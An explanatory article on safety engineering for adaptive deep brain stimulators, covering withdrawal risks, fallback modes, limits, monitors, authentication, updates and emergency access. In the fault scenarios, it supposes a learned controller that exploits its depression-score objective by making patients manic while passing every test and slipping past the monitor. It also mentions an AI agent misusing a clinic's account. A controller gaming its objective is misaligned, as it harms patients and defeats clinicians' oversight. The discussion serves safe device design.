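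When deep brain stimulation stops, the symptoms of dystonia, which makes muscles contract involuntarily, return in two stages. Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues (*Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, 2021) switched off stimulation in 12 people with dystonia of the neck. With stimulation on, their symptoms were 67% milder than before surgery. That improvement fell to 27% within half an hour of switching off and to 4% after two days. One patient got worse so abruptly that the team restarted stimulation within ten minutes.

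In psychiatric conditions, the main danger of stopping stimulation is a sudden return of despair. *Rebound of affective symptoms following acute cessation of deep brain stimulation* (Ooms, Blankers and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulation was switched off for a week. Their anxiety and depression scores rose to about 40% above their levels before surgery. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Kilian, Bewernick and colleagues, 2020) describes the same study but reports a rebound of nearly that size in only two patients. A typical reaction would call for more caution than a rare one. Everyone involved also knew that stimulation was off, so fear of relapse may have made the scores worse.

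Accidental stops avoid some of that bias, since patients often do not know that the stimulation has stopped. Kilian and colleagues found reports of 16 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulation had stopped by accident, and 13 of them worsened quickly. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man who left his charger at home during a four-day trip. His compulsions, depression and suicidal feelings returned in full over about 24 hours.

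Not every patient reacts this way. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* reports a man who was almost free of symptoms when a routine check showed that his battery had died long before. But *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* found in interviews that some patients whose compulsions had never improved felt worse when stimulation stopped than they had before treatment. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a device is safe to switch off just because it does not seem to be working.

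Kilian and colleagues found that when stimulation for depression stopped, relapse could begin within a day or build up over four to six weeks. One patient attempted suicide after a battery ran out. Two research teams had planned to switch stimulation off without telling patients when, but both dropped the plan after their first three patients became significantly worse.

Restarting stimulation does not always restore the benefit immediately. In *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, obsessions fell by about half within 30 minutes of a planned restart. But *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* describes a patient with depression who went several weeks without a working battery, needed hospital care for suicidal thoughts, and took several months to recover fully after the battery was replaced. The long gap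 may have slowed the recovery, which is a reason to detect a loss of stimulation within hours.

### Choosing a fallback mode

Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, some of whom work for stimulator manufacturers, set out how a closed-loop stimulator should handle faults in *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2026). They recommend that designers define exit criteria, meaning evidence that casts doubt on whether the automatic stimulation is still appropriate. When a device meets these criteria, it should enter its fallback mode and stay there until its records show that the problem is over.

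Designers have four main options for what the device does next:

- Stop. The generator delivers nothing. This is the right choice if the generator itself is producing the wrong current, because no setting can then be trusted.
- Taper. The generator lowers the strength gradually to zero. This gives the patient time to get help, but it needs a working generator and some remaining charge. The studies above concern sudden stops, so they do not show whether a taper prevents withdrawal or only delays it.
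- Hold the last validated settings. The device keeps the strength it was using when its checks last gave normal results. This suits a brief loss of signal. Over several days, a strength that was right for one evening may be wrong, and a slow fault may have begun before any check detected it.
- Revert to fixed stimulation. The device delivers a constant strength that the clinician has already tested on that patient. The patient loses the automatic adjustment but keeps the treatment.

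NeuroPace's epilepsy implant suspends treatment when its battery is nearly empty, when it finds an internal error it cannot correct, or when it detects interference from electrical surgical tools. In the last two cases, treatment stays off until a clinician reprograms or replaces the implant, so a patient could leave hospital after an unrelated operation with treatment still off.

Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease can fall back to continuous stimulation. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) explains that patients with Medtronic's system, on sale in Japan since 2020, can pause the adaptive function themselves. Stimulation then continues at a fixed level that the clinician has programmed.

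The table matches fallback modes to conditions. The last column is an inference from the evidence above rather than an established standard.

| Condition | What a sudden stop can cause | When | Fallback that usually fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | Immobility; in some patients, a life-threatening withdrawal syndrome | Hours to days | Fixed stimulation |
| Essential tremor | A surge of tremor | At once, easing within about three days | Fixed stimulation |
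| Dystonia | Return of muscle contractions | Partly at once, fully within two days | Fixed stimulation |
| Epilepsy treated with short bursts | Loss of protection against seizures | From the next seizure | Stop, and alert the clinic |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Return of compulsions, anxiety and suicidal thoughts | Hours to about a week | Fixed stimulation |
| Depression | Relapse and suicidal thoughts | A day to six weeks | Fixed stimulation, and prompt contact with the patient |

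The fixed level must be one the patient has lived with, ideally for several days, and the clinic should retest it as the illness changes. Choosing it takes skill, and Marks and colleagues cite an FDA warning that people who supervise automatic systems can become complacent and lose practice. A psychiatrist who has not set a constant level by hand for three years may choose a poor one.

Leaving the fallback mode also needs planning. When Honkanen and colleagues switched stimulation back on, four patients had brief nausea, dizziness, tingling or trouble speaking, and these tended to be the patients with stronger stimulation. Raising the strength gradually might have prevented these symptoms.

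### Limits on the current

The first defence is a current limit built into the generator's circuits, where software cannot change it. The limit holds even if a programming error or a tampered update sets the current too high, so it protects brain tissue from the most extreme settings. A limit stored in software is weaker. In the Flow headset, one built-in credential was enough to override such a limit.

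A hardware limit has to be wide enough for every patient who might use the device. Marks and colleagues point out that a setting the device can deliver may still be inadvisable, because it may cause pain or affect neighbouring parts of the brain. A hardware cap also does not prevent too little stimulation.

The clinician sets a safe envelope for each patient, narrower than the range of stimulation the device can deliver. The envelope limits what a controller can do if it has learned something harmful or received a false signal. Medtronic's adaptive system allows a lower limit of zero. For a patient at risk of withdrawal, an envelope that includes zero still prevents too much stimulation, but it doesn't prevent the controller from stopping stimulation altogether.

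An envelope cannot prevent harm from settings inside it. Suppose a psychiatrist allows a strength between 2 and 5 on an arbitrary scale, and the example device normally averages 3. If the controller gets stuck at 5, the patient receives 67% more stimulation than usual each day, even though the device stays within its limits. The patient might become manic, or might only sleep badly for months.

Limits on total stimulation can narrow this gap. NeuroPace's implant delivers at most five treatments in a row for each event it detects, and the clinician also sets a daily maximum. If the example device allowed a daily total equal to an average strength of 3.5, a controller stuck at 5 would reach it after about 17 hours, and the device could then switch to fixed stimulation. A controller that averaged 3.4 every day for a year would never reach the limit, and only someone watching the patient could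 tell whether that was too much.

### An independent monitor

A monitor is a separate, simple circuit or program that watches the controller and can trigger the fallback mode. It can check the battery, the lead's electrical resistance, the size of each change in stimulation strength and the time spent at either limit. Its rules should be few enough for a reviewer to test completely, which is impossible with a large learned model.

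As with a second alarm signal, the benefit of a monitor depends on it failing independently of the controller. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, they may miss the same faults.

This kind of monitor protects against stuck software, broken leads and sudden jumps, but it cannot detect a controller that works smoothly towards a misaligned objective. It can also intervene too often, and a device that keeps leaving its normal mode gives poor treatment.

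### Commands, updates and rollback

An implant that authenticates every command rejects those from equipment it does not recognise. This is the main defence against a stranger with a radio, and the Leuven team found it missing from a commercial neurostimulator. Authentication does not stop a partner with the patient's phone, a dishonest employee or an AI agent using a clinic's account.

Authentication also uses power. Siddiqi and Strydis (2019), in *Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices*, warn that an attacker could drain an implant's battery by repeatedly making it check false credentials. They favour an implant that runs these checks only on energy drawn from the incoming signal and switches to its own battery once it has accepted the sender.

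Signed updates let a manufacturer repair an implant without surgery and let the implant reject software that someone has altered. A valid signature does not show that the software is safe, because a manufacturer can sign a faulty controller and a thief who obtains the signing key can sign a malicious one. The implant should also keep its current version until the new one has fully arrived and passed its checks, so that a lost connection does not leave the patient with an incomplete program.

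Rollback means returning to an earlier controller. It works well when a new version causes trouble soon after release and the old one is still suitable. After a year, the old controller may no longer fit the patient's brain signals. Rollback can also bring back a security flaw that an update had fixed, so a device should accept only earlier versions that the manufacturer still considers secure. Rollback does not undo anything the faulty version did to the patient's brain, savings or relationships.

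### A stop the patient can reach

A physical stop works without a password, a phone or a network, so it is useful if the app has failed or an intruder has locked the patient out. People with NeuroPace's implant can suspend treatment by holding a magnet within an inch of it, unless the clinician has disabled this function. Treatment resumes when they take the magnet away.

For most conditions in the table, the magnet should trigger fixed stimulation, and a second, deliberate step should stop stimulation completely. The patient needs this second step if the fixed level feels wrong. Anyone close enough to the patient, including an abuser, can also use a physical control.

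A physical stop works only if someone notices a problem and wants to end it, so it offers little protection to a patient who is manic and feels wonderful, or to one who is too depressed to act. The FDA summary rules out Medtronic's DBS system for people who can neither operate the patient's control device nor get the help they need to do so.

### The emergency-access dilemma

An unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital where no one has seen the implant before. Staff may need to find out what it does, prepare it for a scan or change its output within minutes. Stronger checks on the device are more likely to keep them out. Siddiqi and Strydis note that a secret key shared in advance between an implant and its usual programmer makes emergency access impossible, because a paramedic's equipment will not have the key.

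In a review of six published designs for protecting an implant's battery from false requests, only two clearly allowed emergency access, and those were also the only two listed with a published weakness. Six designs are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern shows how hard it is to let unfamiliar clinicians in during an emergency while keeping attackers out.

In the 2011 project *Securing Wireless Medical Implants*, Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues moved the security outside the body by building a "shield", a portable radio device that the patient keeps close to the implant. It blocks commands from unknown equipment, hides the implant's transmissions from eavesdroppers and relays data to the patient's doctor in encrypted form. A doctor can turn it off in an emergency. The shield could protect people who already have insecure implants because it doesn't require changing the implant.

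The team tested the shield with Medtronic heart implants surrounded by meat to imitate a body. The shield stopped unauthorised commands from a standard programmer at every position tested. An attacker with a much stronger transmitter could still succeed by getting closer, which the team calls an intrinsic limitation, but the shield could detect the attempt and raise an alarm.

The other proposal, from Marin and colleagues at Leuven, replaces a password with touch. The neurostimulator generates a new key from one of the patient's body signals and sends it to the programmer through a separate, secret channel that requires contact with the patient. The two devices don't need to share a secret beforehand, so any hospital with a compatible programmer could connect. The key from one session would not reveal earlier or later keys.

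| | External shield | Touch-based key |
|---|---|---|
| Works with existing implants | Yes | No, it needs minor hardware changes |
| How an emergency doctor gets in | Turns the shield off | Touches the patient with a compatible programmer |
| If the patient forgets or loses something | Protection disappears | Protection remains |
| Main gap against strangers | Strong transmitters at close range | Anyone who can get close enough to touch |
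| Protection from someone at home | Very little | Very little |

The shield's main practical weakness is that a patient has to carry and charge it every day for years. A touch-based key avoids this, but it relies on patients refusing contact with people they distrust. An unconscious patient cannot refuse, and someone who lives with an abuser may not be able to either. Both projects produced working prototypes, but neither publication describes a commercial product, and it is unclear whether any manufacturer has since adopted either design.

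A device can ease the conflict between security and emergency access by separating emergency controls from its other settings. Emergency staff usually need to make the implant safe, which a magnet can do without giving access to the settings. Changing the limits or installing a new controller is rarely urgent, so it can require full authentication. The patient could also carry a card that identifies the device and explains its fallback mode and the danger of stopping it.

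### Agreeing in advance what a controller may learn

Approval normally applies to a particular version of a device, and significant changes need another review. Medtronic's adaptive function went through this process as supplement 478 to an application that the FDA first approved in 1997. A controller that changes every few weeks would be hard to review this way.

A predetermined change control plan offers an alternative, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and the FDA reviews them before they are made. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. The guidance covers devices that use AI, including those that go through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest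 route. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that changes covered by a plan need no new application, but that the guidance explains when a change still needs one.

This guidance dates from August 2025. According to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA also planned to complete broader guidance on such plans for all medical devices that fiscal year.

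It is unclear whether any neurostimulator has such a plan. Approved adaptive DBS systems have no learned controller that would need one, but the example device does. Its plan could let retraining change how the controller weighs different brain signals, but not the goal of retraining, the stimulation limits, the part of the brain stimulated or the fallback mode. Each new version would have to pass the agreed tests before release.

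How much protection the plan gives depends on which tests it uses. If the company trains each controller to improve the depression score and then tests it on the same score, a controller that exploits the score will pass every time. The plan should include outcomes that retraining does not use, such as sleep, spending and reports from relatives. It should also state what result would make the company withdraw a version.

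### When the manufacturer stops supporting the device

Several of these defences assume that the manufacturer still exists. Second Sight, a US company, made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision by stimulating the retina. The implant received signals from a camera in a pair of glasses and a processor worn on the body. The company stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. In 2022, the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had Second Sight implants that were obsolete and unsupported.

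Second Sight's implant was only one part of its system, so a broken processor could end a person's artificial vision even if everything in the eye still worked. Its customers kept their hardware but could not rely on anyone to repair it. In Rita Leggett's case, surgeons removed the implant because its maker, NeuroVista, had failed.

Strong security can make it harder to support an implant after its manufacturer closes. If only the company can sign updates, nobody can fix weaknesses discovered after that. If the devices clinics use to program the implant must check in with the company's servers, clinics may lose access when the servers shut down. An independent body could hold the signing keys, technical documents and a stock of spare parts, and release them if the company fails. The implant should also be able to deliver fixed stimulation indefinitely without the cloud, and any authorised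 clinic should be able to control it.

### Three faults in the example device

Suppose first that the sensing lead wears out. The signal weakens, the learned model wrongly indicates that the patient is well, and the controller lowers stimulation to the bottom of its range. The hardware limit and the envelope do not react, because the stimulation strength is still within the allowed range. After a day, the monitor detects that the lead's resistance has changed and that the controller has stayed at its lower limit for an unusually long time. It switches the device to fixed stimulation and alerts the patient and the clinic.

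If the psychiatrist set the lower limit at a strength that still gives some relief, the patient may notice little in that first day. If the limit is zero, a relapse could already have begun. The cloud service also has to discard recordings made since the fault started, or the next controller will learn from them. The device returns to automatic control only when the clinic has confirmed that the signal is reliable.

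The second fault is a new controller that raises mood ratings by making some patients mildly manic. All the technical layers work as designed, but none of them prevents this. The generator accepts the controller because the company has signed it, stimulation stays within every limit, the monitor detects nothing unusual, and patients who feel marvellous do not use the magnet.

Releasing a new version of the controller in stages would limit how many people a faulty version harms. Suppose 10,000 people have the device and the new version makes 8% of them manic, compared with 4% under the old one. If the company gives the new version to 100 people first, about eight become manic on it instead of 800. Eight cases might not stand out from the expected four, so the company would need to investigate each one rather than wait for a statistically convincing pattern. Once relatives report that patients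 are going without sleep and spending recklessly, the clinic can move those patients to fixed stimulation, and the company can return the rest of the group to the previous version.

In the third case, the battery runs flat while the patient is abroad. Every defence inside the generator needs power, so the implant can no longer taper stimulation, switch to a fallback mode or sound an alarm. Protection therefore has to start before the battery is empty. When the charge falls to a set reserve, the device could turn off its radio recordings and continue at a fixed strength, while the app warns the patient and, with permission, a chosen contact. If the phone later loses its connection to the implant, the app can warn them again.

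Recharging a brain stimulator may not restart stimulation. Kilian and colleagues describe a German police officer whose depression had improved greatly during seven years of stimulation. His battery ran out, and stimulation stayed off after he recharged it. He became hopeless and had suicidal thoughts. He told the clinic how ill he was, but discovered the cause only about two months later, in November 2019, when he happened to check the device. He did not recover fully until the following May, after doctors had adjusted the settings.

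After charging, the example device should therefore return to the state it was in before the power failed. If the patient had been using it, stimulation would restart at the tested fixed level and rise gradually, and the app would report that it was on. If the patient had chosen to stop, it would stay off. A hospital abroad would need a compatible charger more urgently than a password, and its staff would need to know that a patient could already be suicidal a day after stimulation stopped.
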